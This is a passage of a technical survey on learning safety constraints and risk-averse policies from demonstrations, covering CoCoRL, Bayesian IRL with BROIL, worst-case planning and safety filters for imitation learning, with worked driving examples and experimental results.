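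Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. For example, a driver who speeds 10% of the time and is too close 11% of the time falls just outside the triangle. The rule 3 × speeding + 4 × closeness ≤ 70 forbids this driving but allows that of all three drivers. The triangle also excludes a driver who never speeds and never gets too close, because the method does not assume that less speeding is safer. A designer who knows that it is safer could extend the hull to include lower figures.

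If the drivers are also optimal for rewards that are weighted sums of the same features, the learner can identify some policies as unsafe. For example, a policy of speeding 26% of the time and being too close 2% of the time lies beyond Ann's policy, in a direction away from both Ben's and Cleo's. If Ann's driving scores at least as well as Ben's and Cleo's under such a reward, and better than at least one of them, this policy scores better still. Since Ann did not choose it, a rule must forbid it.

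CoCoRL also has a performance guarantee if the demonstrators are optimal or Boltzmann-rational. As the number of demonstrations grows, the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy tends to zero, provided the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has, which can increase very quickly with the number of features.

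### CoCoRL against IRL

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids that had 20 goals and limited how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. They compared it with three adaptations of IRL. One averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration. The other two inferred a shared penalty, one alongside separate task rewards and the other with the true task rewards given. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their return approached the best safe return as demonstrations accumulated. The IRL methods generally broke the limits, including the one given the true task rewards.

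One baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for each new task. It matched CoCoRL exactly on the original tasks and on new goals. But when the agent's moves became deterministic, the stored policies broke the limits and CoCoRL's did not. CoCoRL can adapt to new transition probabilities because it transfers the limits and computes a new policy.

The second test was a simulated road junction. The rules allowed speeding in at most 20% of time steps, driving too close to other vehicles in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and collisions in 5%. CoCoRL kept to these rules on the original tasks, when it had to go straight on after seeing only left and right turns, and when other drivers became more aggressive. IRL usually avoided collisions, which themselves reduced the task reward, but broke the rules on speed and distance. It did worse on the new task, probably because the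 penalty it had learned was no longer the right size.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns here. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. The demonstrations came from a program that optimised simulated drivers under the true rules, and the researchers gave CoCoRL exactly the four features that appeared in those rules. With real drivers, someone would have to guess which features matter, and the guarantee does not cover dangers that the features leave out.

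### Safe on average

The convex-hull guarantee concerns expected costs. Suppose Cleo speeds for 10% of every trip, and a robot speeds for all of one trip in ten and none of the others. Their averages are the same, so CoCoRL accepts both. Over the worst tenth of trips, though, Cleo speeds 10% of the time and the robot 100%. If the real rule limits speeding to 20% of any single trip, the robot breaks it. The designer could add a feature that records whether a trip has passed 20%, but only if they already suspect such a rule.

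The guarantee is stronger for events that no demonstrator ever causes. If the drivers' true collision rate is zero, every policy in the hull has an expected collision count of zero, so it never collides. But the learner must estimate that rate from recordings, which may not include a rare collision.

### One constraint for many known tasks

A learner that knows the task rewards does not have to treat everything outside the hull as unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) generates runs with higher task reward than the demonstrations and infers that each must break a shared constraint. This method requires a model of how the robot moves. It finds a guaranteed subset of the unsafe states, so it can miss others, whereas CoCoRL finds a guaranteed subset of the safe policies.

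Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks and standard reinforcement learning. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Like Anwar and colleagues' method, the algorithm alternates between training within the current constraint and updating it, but it trains a separate policy for each task. Each update selects the constraint that penalises these policies most heavily relative to the demonstrators, on average over the tasks. Every candidate constraint must allow all the demonstrators' behaviour.

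With demonstrations of a single task, the algorithm may forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Demonstrations of other tasks show that some of that behavior is safe. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining all ten also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the robot matched the demonstrators' reward and safety. These reward and safety results are for the ten training tasks, so the main evidence about new tasks is how closely the learned constraint matches the maze.

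Recovering a constraint exactly takes much more data. A sufficient condition is to have one optimal demonstrator for every state-action pair, each limited by the constraint and none equivalent to a mixture of the others. A 10 by 10 grid with 5 actions would need 500 demonstrators to meet this condition. Kim, Swamy and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker guarantee. With enough tasks drawn at random, the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrators on safety and reward, averaged over future tasks. If one task in 1,000 is an emergency, a learned constraint that fails in every emergency could still satisfy this guarantee.

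One criticism of CoCoRL is that it replays past behaviour, so it could perform very badly on a new task. The grid results support this, since CoCoRL did no better on new goals than picking a stored policy. Those experiments used the occupancy of each state-action pair as a feature, so the convex hull of the demonstrations contained little besides mixtures of what the demonstrators did. In the junction experiment, which used only four safety features, CoCoRL learned to drive straight on without ever seeing it done. How far the criticism applies therefore depends on which features the designer chooses.

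### What the learned constraint describes

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an ideal constraint learner forbids all states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a tree 8 metres away has not crashed yet, but it will if it needs 10 metres to stop and has no room to swerve, so no safe demonstration includes this state. With several tasks, the result holds if the demonstrations together cover the safe states.

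The learned constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. A car with better brakes might stop in 5 metres, but a learner that reused the first car's constraint would still forbid it from being 8 metres from the tree at that speed. In simulations with about 200 start-goal pairs, Qadri and colleagues found that the less agile of two vehicles produced the larger forbidden region. They suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of those constraints forbid.

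When a robot will not change, a constraint of this kind is useful because it marks the last point at which the robot can still avoid failure. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used such a constraint to train a *control barrier function*, which assigns each state a number that should be at least 0 where the robot can stay safe. A filter then makes the smallest change to the robot's commands that keeps this number from falling below 0. Training normally requires examples labelled safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai took these labels from the constraint, which they learned with a variation of the multi-task method.

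| Simulated system | Collisions: learned labels | Collisions: true labels | Success: learned labels | Success: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor, which had a collision rate of 17.1%. A shortcut in training was part of the problem, and without it the rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods that also learn from demonstrations did far worse on the quadrotor, with collision rates of 66% and 75%.

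These tests provide little evidence about sharing a constraint across tasks. Only the point robot had varying goals, and Yang and Sibai describe the full multi-task version without testing it. The method also needs the equations of motion and a controller that can do the task without regard to safety. Its performance depends heavily on the threshold at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest tuning the threshold on validation data, but measuring collisions in that data requires some knowledge of the failures the method is supposed to infer.

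### Too few tasks

With few tasks, most of these methods learn constraints that forbid too much, though those learned by Chou and colleagues' method forbid too little. In the point robot example, the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the empty space farther away as unsafe.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, found the same problem when demonstrators had different preferences. On a 6 by 6 grid, one kind of demonstrator liked grass and the other liked rocks, but neither could enter water. The learner had to sort 20 unlabelled runs into two groups, infer each group's preferences and find the shared constraint. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither kind of demonstrator had any reason to visit.

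More runs by the same two kinds of demonstrator would help only if they strayed onto those squares. A third kind of demonstrator, with a reason to cross them, would help much more. The learner can also look for informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint and how uncertain that estimate is. Its tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints.

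### When the concern changes with the task

An ambulance driver with a patient on board may speed 60% of the time, while a school bus driver never speeds. If a designer gives CoCoRL both sets of demonstrations and speeding is the only feature, the hull runs from 0% to 60%, so CoCoRL allows a robot bus to speed for up to 60% of its route. The multi-task method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues fails in a similar way. It considers only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, so it can't learn a general constraint against speeding if the ambulance driver speeds.

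One unsafe driver among the demonstrators has the same effect, and CoCoRL does not detect the problem, because any set of points has a convex hull. Repeated IRL can reveal the error, since the learner may eventually make more mistakes than the bound allows if no single θ fits all the tasks. With ten unknown values, however, that could take more than 1,000 corrections.

A learner could instead allow for several safety standards. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, Multi-Modal ICRL, treats the demonstrations as a mixture from experts who may follow different constraints. Each constraint is then inferred from fewer demonstrations, which brings back the problem of needless caution. The designer could also replace "speeding" with two features, one for trips with a patient on board and one for all other trips. The bus would then keep its limit, and the learner could still use both vehicles' demonstrations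 to infer safe distances. But the designer has to know in advance that a patient on board changes the rule.

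## Acting cautiously when the learned reward is uncertain

Suppose a self-driving car approaches an object in the road unlike anything in its demonstrations. The learner assigns 90% probability to rewards under which driving over the object is worth 10, and 10% to rewards under which it is worth −50. Driving around it is worth 3 in either case. The car has to act before anyone can provide another demonstration.

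This is reward uncertainty, and repetition does not average it out. If the car drives over 100 such objects, it gets either 10 every time or −50 every time.

### Keeping a probability for each reward

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, produces probabilities like these. It starts with a *prior*, the probability of each candidate reward R before any demonstrations, and updates it with the demonstrations D:

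P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The result is the *posterior*. P(D | R) is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward R would have acted as recorded. For each recorded action a in state s, it includes a factor of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where Q is the expected return from taking an action and then behaving optimally, and the sum is over all available actions b.

Suppose a recording shows the driver meeting the object and going round it. With β = 1, the driver would do this about once in 1,100 times if the object were harmless and almost always if it were harmful, so the probability of harm rises from 10% to 99%. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 25%, because a driver who makes many mistakes might have gone round for no reason. The posterior equals the prior for any hazard the demonstrator never met, so if the recordings contain no such object, the probability stays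 at 10%.

There are usually too many candidate rewards to list, so most methods draw a sample of perhaps 2,000 from the posterior. They make small random changes to a reward and tend to keep the new versions that explain the demonstrations well. This is slow because each proposed reward requires solving a planning problem to find Q.

Many learners then discard the uncertainty by planning for either the most likely reward or the average one. In both cases the car drives over the object, because driving over it has a value of 10 under the most likely reward and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.

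### Balancing the average against the worst candidates

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of Brown, Niekum and Petrik, keeps the whole sample. It chooses the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ρ(π, R)],

where ρ(π, R) is the policy's expected return if R is the true reward. The average and the CVaR are both over the posterior, so CVaR here is the average return under the worst share α of candidate rewards. The designer chooses α and λ.

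With α = 0.1, driving over the object has a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −50, while going round it scores 3 on both. The car drives over it only if 4λ − 50(1 − λ) > 3, so λ must be above 53/54, or about 98%. If α is 0.5, the tail includes many harmless candidates, the CVaR of driving over the object rises to −2, and the threshold for λ falls to 83%.

BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program. The unknowns are the occupancy measure u and a threshold σ, and the N sampled rewards are R₁ to R_N. The program maximises

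λ · (1/N) Σᵢ u·Rᵢ + (1 − λ) · [σ − (1/(αN)) Σᵢ max(σ − u·Rᵢ, 0)].

The bracket is the threshold formula for CVaR from the first section, rewritten for returns instead of costs. The constraints are that u is never negative and that, for every state s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the right-hand sum covers all previous states and actions. These constraints ensure that some policy could produce u. An extra variable for each sampled reward replaces the "max" and makes the whole problem linear. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ u(s, b).

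BROIL took about two minutes on a laptop to find a policy for a grid of 3,600 states, once the rewards had been sampled. Brown, Niekum and Petrik compare this with two hours for an earlier method that optimised CVaR over outcomes on a grid of similar size. BROIL's problem is easier because a policy's expected return under each candidate reward depends only on the policy's occupancy measure, so the planner doesn't have to track accumulated reward.

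The same simplification means that BROIL does not account for outcome risk. Suppose every candidate assigns a cost of 21 to the courier finding the bridge blocked. The bridge then has an average cost of 2 under every candidate, so its CVaR over candidates is also 2, and BROIL chooses it over the ring road for any λ. The posterior could not supply the missing information about risk either. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices depend only on expected rewards.

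### Guarding return or guarding regret

BROIL can also replace the return with the policy's margin over the demonstrator, ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik call this margin baseline regret. If the demonstrator always goes round the object, the margin is the return minus 3, so the car's decision does not change. The choice between return and margin matters when the demonstrator's return depends on which reward is right.

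Suppose the demonstrator always drove on gravel, and the car can now take either gravel or metal plates. Two candidate rewards are equally likely, and the designer guards only against the worse one:

| | Gravel | Plates | Plates minus gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −10 | −9 | +1 |
| Candidate B | −2 | −8 | −6 |

If the car maximises its worst-case return, it takes the plates, where the worst return is −9, compared with −10 on gravel. If it maximises its worst-case margin over the demonstrator, it stays on gravel, where the margin is always 0, because taking the plates could leave it 6 worse off than the demonstrator. The first criterion protects against candidate rewards under which every option has a low return, even though the car can do little about them. Limiting regret relative to the demonstrator keeps the car closer to familiar behaviour, which is sensible if the demonstrator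 was competent.

The same difference appeared in a small grid world. A single demonstration showed that white cells were better than red ones, but not by how much. With λ = 0 and the worst 5% of 2,000 sampled rewards as the tail, the regret version avoided red cells completely. The return version took a shortcut through a red cell because white cells might also carry a large penalty.

### What hedging achieved in tests

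In BROIL's other experiment, a factory chooses at each of four stages of wear whether to replace a machine's parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The experiment used only a prior, with no demonstrations. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and the worst 1% of candidates as the tail, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved return in the tail while lowering expected return only a little.

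In the grid world, BROIL had better mean and tail performance than maximum entropy IRL and a worst-case method. But Brown, Niekum and Petrik scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL optimised over, which favours BROIL. They deliberately did not choose a true reward, so the comparison doesn't show how well BROIL would do under the demonstrator's actual preferences.

PG-BROIL, Javed and colleagues' version of BROIL for continuous tasks, scores each practice run under every candidate reward and gives extra weight to the candidates under which the current policy does worst. With λ = 0.15 and α = 0.1, one of these candidates counts 58 times as much as an equally likely candidate outside the group.

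The most informative test of hedging used the robot arm described earlier. A region that no demonstration had entered sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The posterior weight for that region ranged from −1 to +1. All three learners below used the same preferences between demonstrations, and the last two also used the same posterior:

| Objective | Steps at the target | Steps in the unknown region |
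|---|---|---|
| Single most likely reward | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average reward | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Average and worst tenth (PG-BROIL) | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of hedging better than the comparison with RAIL does. The arm avoided the unknown region with no apparent loss in task performance, although results varied widely between runs.

In the rubbish-collecting test, hedging also helped the robot collect more rubbish. A robot that optimised the average reward collected 1.6 pieces per run, about a fifth as many as PG-BROIL. The average reward gave similar weight to collecting rubbish and to being in the white area where the rubbish lay. Many candidate rewards penalised being in the white area, so a cautious robot could not rely on staying there for reward and had to collect rubbish.

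The best λ that Javed and colleagues found was 0.8 for this task and 0.3 for the Atari game Boxing. A designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot pick the best λ this way. Extreme caution also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 on both the mean and CVaR, even though it was meant to optimise only CVaR.

### Preparing for every consistent reward

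A designer who distrusts the prior can drop the probabilities. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all rewards consistent with the demonstrations. A reward is consistent if the expert's expected return under that reward is within ε of the best possible.

Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and two basic rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. A learner that must do at least as well as the expert under each reward takes the top route. Their method takes the bottom route because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

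One method treats the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary who picks the reward. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards, and the adversary finds the consistent reward that is worst for the agent's past policies. Both add random noise to keep their choices from swinging predictably. The final policy follows one of the agent's T policies, chosen at random. The gap between its guaranteed return and the best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

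In the main test, an expert acted in a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also had a fifth. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and preferred the same familiar terrain as the expert. Demonstrations without the fifth terrain cannot restrict its reward, so the adversary can always assign it the lowest value the designer allows. That value determines how long a detour the agent will take to avoid that terrain.

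Worst-case planning is too cautious when something is unfamiliar but probably harmless. Suppose the probability that the object in the road is harmful falls from 10% to 0.1%. Driving over it is worth 9.94 on average and 9.4 over the worst tenth of candidate rewards, so BROIL drives over it for any λ. A worst-case planner still goes round, because a candidate reward under which the object is harmful is still consistent with the demonstrations. If every route contains something unfamiliar, the planner may not move at all.

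Huang and colleagues' experiments show signs of this. They used only grids on which an agent could still reach the goal under every consistent reward, which excluded the maps where worst-case planning would be most likely to get stuck. In a pole-balancing task, they added a blue block that reduced the agent's reward by 2 per step and a yellow block that increased it by 2 per step. An agent that had seen only an expert avoiding the blue block avoided both blocks. After they added an expert who had used the yellow block, the agent used it too.

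More demonstrations of familiar situations therefore do not stop a worst-case planner from being overly cautious. The agent needs a demonstrator who has encountered the unfamiliar thing and accepted it. One advantage over BROIL is that worst-case planning stays cautious even when the prior badly underestimates a danger.

### Estimating the possible loss and asking for help

A learner can also use a posterior to estimate how much return it might be losing. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample rewards from the posterior and calculate a policy's loss under each one, where loss is the best possible return minus the policy's return. They then sort the losses and find the value at risk, a high percentile such as the 95th, with a small allowance for sampling error.

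They compared it with a worst-case bound on three driving policies, given one demonstration of a driver who avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. A lower bound should mean a better policy:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
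| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because it covers every reward, even those that explain the demonstration poorly, and the safe policy's lane use differed most from the demonstrator's. The posterior gave little weight to rewards based mainly on lane use, because the demonstrator steered around cars and showed no preference between lanes.

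The accuracy of these bounds depends on the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum also tested demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate when the model's β was between 1 and 10. With β = 50, the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices and often underestimated its loss. This error is dangerous because the learner appears most confident when its model overstates the demonstrator's reliability.

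In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the learner uses the 95th-percentile loss to decide where to ask for help. It finds the best policy for the most likely reward, estimates that policy's 95th-percentile loss from every possible starting state, and asks for a demonstration where the loss is greatest. It repeats this until the loss is below a limit in every state.

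On one grid world with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-aware questions to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The risk-aware method can also show the demonstrator a short run and ask which parts were bad. An earlier method, which chose runs by expected information gain, learned more per question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. In a table-setting task, the learner placed a vase and a spoon more accurately with risk-aware questions than with random ones. A program with a known preference answered the questions in that comparison, although the researchers then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

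Value at risk can miss an unlikely but large loss here, as it did on the courier's bridge. If the object in the road has a 4% chance of being harmful, driving over it risks a loss of 53, but the 95th-percentile loss is 0. The learner then has no reason to ask about the object and may declare itself ready. A learner that used CVaR would ask, because the average loss over the worst 5% of candidates is 42.4.

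Bajgar, Gould and colleagues criticise the method for a different reason. A large possible loss from one starting state may come from a decision much later in the run, where a question would be more useful. Their method, PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether each action in the current policy is right, nearly right or wrong. It is the first active IRL method with a performance guarantee for noisy demonstrators, though it assumes that the learner knows β and that there are finitely many states and actions. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected return is within ε of the best. With δ = 5%, a policy that drives over the 4% object can still qualify, because the guarantee does not depend on how large the loss is in the remaining cases.

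### Mud that the demonstrator never saw

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested caution about unfamiliar terrain on a simulated ground vehicle. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, with some grass nearby and no mud. The vehicle then had to cross a village with asphalt, grass and mud.

Ellis and colleagues' method is close to inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, rather than as the exact objective. Their method uses demonstrations as the evidence instead. They considered 64 reward functions, giving each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, and measured the learner's uncertainty about each weight from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it gets its average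 weight under the posterior.

| Route | Time in mud: maximum entropy | Time in mud: uniform prior | Time in mud: informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Maximum entropy IRL left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0, so it preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian versions avoided mud entirely on two of the three routes. This made the journey over 60% longer on the second route, while the lengths were similar on the others.

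This improvement came from mud's negative average weight, which made the vehicle avoid it, and not from the rule for uncertain terrain. The rule never applied because its threshold was 0.99, while the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Mud's average weight was negative largely because the allowed weights average −0.5 before any demonstrations. Allowed weights from −1 to 2 would have started the average at +0.5 and could have made mud attractive. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have activated the rule, but with the uniform prior it would have given grass and mud the same weight of −2, even though the demonstrator had driven near grass and never seen mud.

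### Extending the approach to larger problems

Most Bayesian IRL methods sample rewards one at a time, which limits them to small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce QVIRL, which avoids repeated planning by training a neural network to estimate a distribution over the optimal Q-values. The reward for an action is then its Q-value minus the expected discounted value of the next state. QVIRL learned a simulated highway task and two Atari games, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It can also produce policies that optimise CVaR over the posterior.

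QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data. An expert's recordings leave out the unfamiliar states where uncertainty estimates matter most, so Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues recommend adding states from the learner's own practice or from non-expert runs. Their standard version also describes uncertainty with a bell curve, which can understate a rare but severe possibility. For the value of driving over the object, a bell curve with the same mean and spread gives a CVaR of about −28 over the worst tenth, but the true figure is −50.

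Researchers have applied similar caution to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward inferred from people's judgements. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward for each response, −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], where r is the uncertain reward and τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This is the entropic risk from earlier, applied to reward uncertainty. It approaches the average reward as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks towards zero. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula simplifies to μ − s²/(2τ).

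For the object in the road, the cautious value of driving over it is −27 when τ is 10 and 2.1 when τ is 100. Going round has a value of 3, so driving over the object scores higher only when τ is above about 177. Because the formula uses τ to set the level of caution, there is no separate caution setting to tune. But τ also controls how far training may change the model, and a good value for that need not reflect how bad a mistake would be.

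### Who decides how cautious to be

None of these methods learns the right level of caution from the demonstrator. Brown, Niekum and Petrik contrast a car that meets a strange object with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the floor. The two may be equally uncertain, but the car should be much more careful. Someone has to set α and λ to reflect this difference. A demonstrator who willingly gambles and one who never does could lead to the same posterior and, with the same α and λ, the same policy.

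The prior also limits how bad a disaster the learner will prepare for. BROIL's grid-world experiment scaled the reward weights so that their squares summed to 1. With two penalties and a uniform prior over such weights, the probability that the first is more than 1,000 times the second is about 0.06%. For a factor of 1,000,000, the probability is less than one in a million, so the learner's sample of rewards would almost certainly contain no such reward. As with the hiker who always takes the valley, demonstrations that only avoid the danger would not correct this. A designer who believes that a crash could be a million times worse than a delay has to put that belief into the prior.

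Hedging also fails if the learner's features do not distinguish the hazard from something familiar. Suppose the car's only features are "on the road" and "off the road". A strange object on the road then has the same features as ordinary asphalt, so it is safe under every sampled reward, and the car drives over it even with λ = 0. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a feature that identifies the unknown terrain. A general feature for "unlike anything in the demonstrations" would help with objects that look strange, but not with black ice that looks like a wet road.

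## Adding safety rules from outside the demonstrations

Suppose a racing driver takes a bend at 12 metres per second, and an engineer knows that a robot car may slide off the track above 10. The driver's laps will not reveal this limit, because the driver exceeds it. The engineer has to add it while training the car or while the car drives.

### Penalty, correction or filter

A *run-time filter* checks each action as the car drives and does not change the training. If the trained network outputs a speed of 12, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe speed, 10.

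An engineer can add a *penalty* to the training loss. Imitation alone minimises ½(v − 12)², where v is the network's speed. If the engineer adds λ × ½(v − 10)² whenever v exceeds 10, the total loss is smallest at v = 10 + 2/(1 + λ). A weight λ of 1 gives a speed of 11, a weight of 9 gives 10.2 and a weight of 99 gives 10.02. No finite weight gives exactly 10, because the penalty's slope is zero there while the imitation loss still favours a higher speed. Very large weights also make training unstable. If each training step changes v by a tenth of the slope of the loss, a weight of 99 changes a speed of 10.5 to 5.7 in one step.

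The engineer could allow for the excess by penalising speeds above a stricter limit. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* derives how much stricter to make limits with straight edges. The margin is ρ/√(δ/n), where ρ bounds how far flight conditions may differ from the plan, δ is the accepted risk and n is the number of limits. With two limits and a 5% risk, the margin is 6.3ρ. But the researchers chose ρ by trial, tested the method only on a simulated drone and did not report how often the drone broke the limits.

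A *correction towards the safe set* also happens during training, but in separate steps. One imitation step of the same size as before raises the speed from 10 to 10.2. Training then pauses imitation and moves the speed back towards 10. If each safety step halves the excess, the speed is 10.025 after three steps and about 10.001 after eight. The demonstrations do not affect these steps, so the engineer can get closer to the limit by adding more safety steps.

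### Cao and Borrelli's racing car

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a safety filter's corrections to train a neural network. Each round starts with one ordinary imitation step. For each state in a training sample, the filter then finds the safe action closest to the network's current action, and a block of safety steps trains the network to output those actions. The number of safety steps per round grows with the logarithm of the training time, reaching eight in the racing test. After training, the network drives without the filter.

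The best version recalculates the safe actions used as training targets before every safety step. A network uses the same weights in every state, so it usually cannot match all the targets at once. If the targets are fixed, training can stall with an action still outside the safe set because the network cannot represent its target. Recalculating the targets means the network only has to keep moving its actions towards the safe set.

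The test used a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was a control program that left the track or turned the wrong way in about a quarter of episodes. Training used DAgger, in which the expert drives at first, the learner gradually takes over, and the expert records the action it would have taken in every state the car reaches. The filter accepted an action if the car could then brake and steer towards the centre line without leaving the track in the next 15 steps.

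| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Plain imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (its best) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Separate safety steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Cao and Borrelli's method was as fast as plain imitation and had about a sixth as many violations as the penalty method at its best weight. Safe demonstrations alone were not enough, since a network that imitated the filtered expert still broke the limits in 6.7% of episodes.

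Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe. The results also became erratic, with the number of violating episodes ranging from 8 to 73 out of 120 across six training runs. Knowing a good weight for one problem helps little in choosing one for another. In a simpler control task, where Cao and Borrelli could calculate the best safe plan, the safest penalty weight was 1,000. Penalties can still be useful. In Cao, Joa and Borrelli's earlier *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025), adding a penalty reduced unsafe deviations from the expert and shortened training.

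The new method also has a weight, which sets the size of the safety steps. Weights of 10 and 100 both worked well, with violations in 1.2% of episodes overall. At weights of 1 or less, violations occurred in 12.7% of episodes, slightly worse than the penalty method's 9.1%. The designer still has to choose a weight, but it only has to be large enough.

### Why the theory does not explain the racing result

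Cao and Borrelli prove that violations on the training states shrink to zero if each safety step consistently moves the network's actions towards the safe set. Under a stricter condition on the errors in both kinds of step, they also bound the distance from the best safe policy. They state that racing does not meet these conditions. The filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions it checked, and 88% to 95% of the resulting squared change in the network's output occurred in states that needed no correction. Slowing the car at one bend also altered how it drove elsewhere.

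They traced the improvement to the data instead. The safety steps changed how the car drove during training, and therefore which states the expert labelled. A new network trained by plain imitation on data from a run with safety steps broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for a network trained on data from a plain imitation run. They did not repeat this with data from the penalty method, so the experiment does not fully explain why that method did worse.

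The guarantee covers only the training states, and Cao and Borrelli recommend a run-time filter as a fallback. They tested the learned policies only without the filter, which leaves open whether the safety steps are better than filtering a plain imitator. The engineer supplied the track boundary as the limit, and the same boundary determined what counted as a violation, so the results would have looked just as good if the engineer had entered the wrong track width. Tests on a real track would reveal such an error, but all the tests were in simulation.

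### How a filter can spoil a learned skill

A safety filter that steers a robot around an obstacle can take it into states that no demonstrator visited, where an imitation policy is unreliable. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. The policy completed 91% of attempts without a filter, but only 4% with a standard one.

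The paper's own filter keeps the robot on its intended path and only slows or stops it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs during a pause still resemble those in the demonstrations. Success rose to 69% when the filter forbade all contact and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. On real tasks, which included taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding a person with a fork, it also outperformed filters that change the robot's path.

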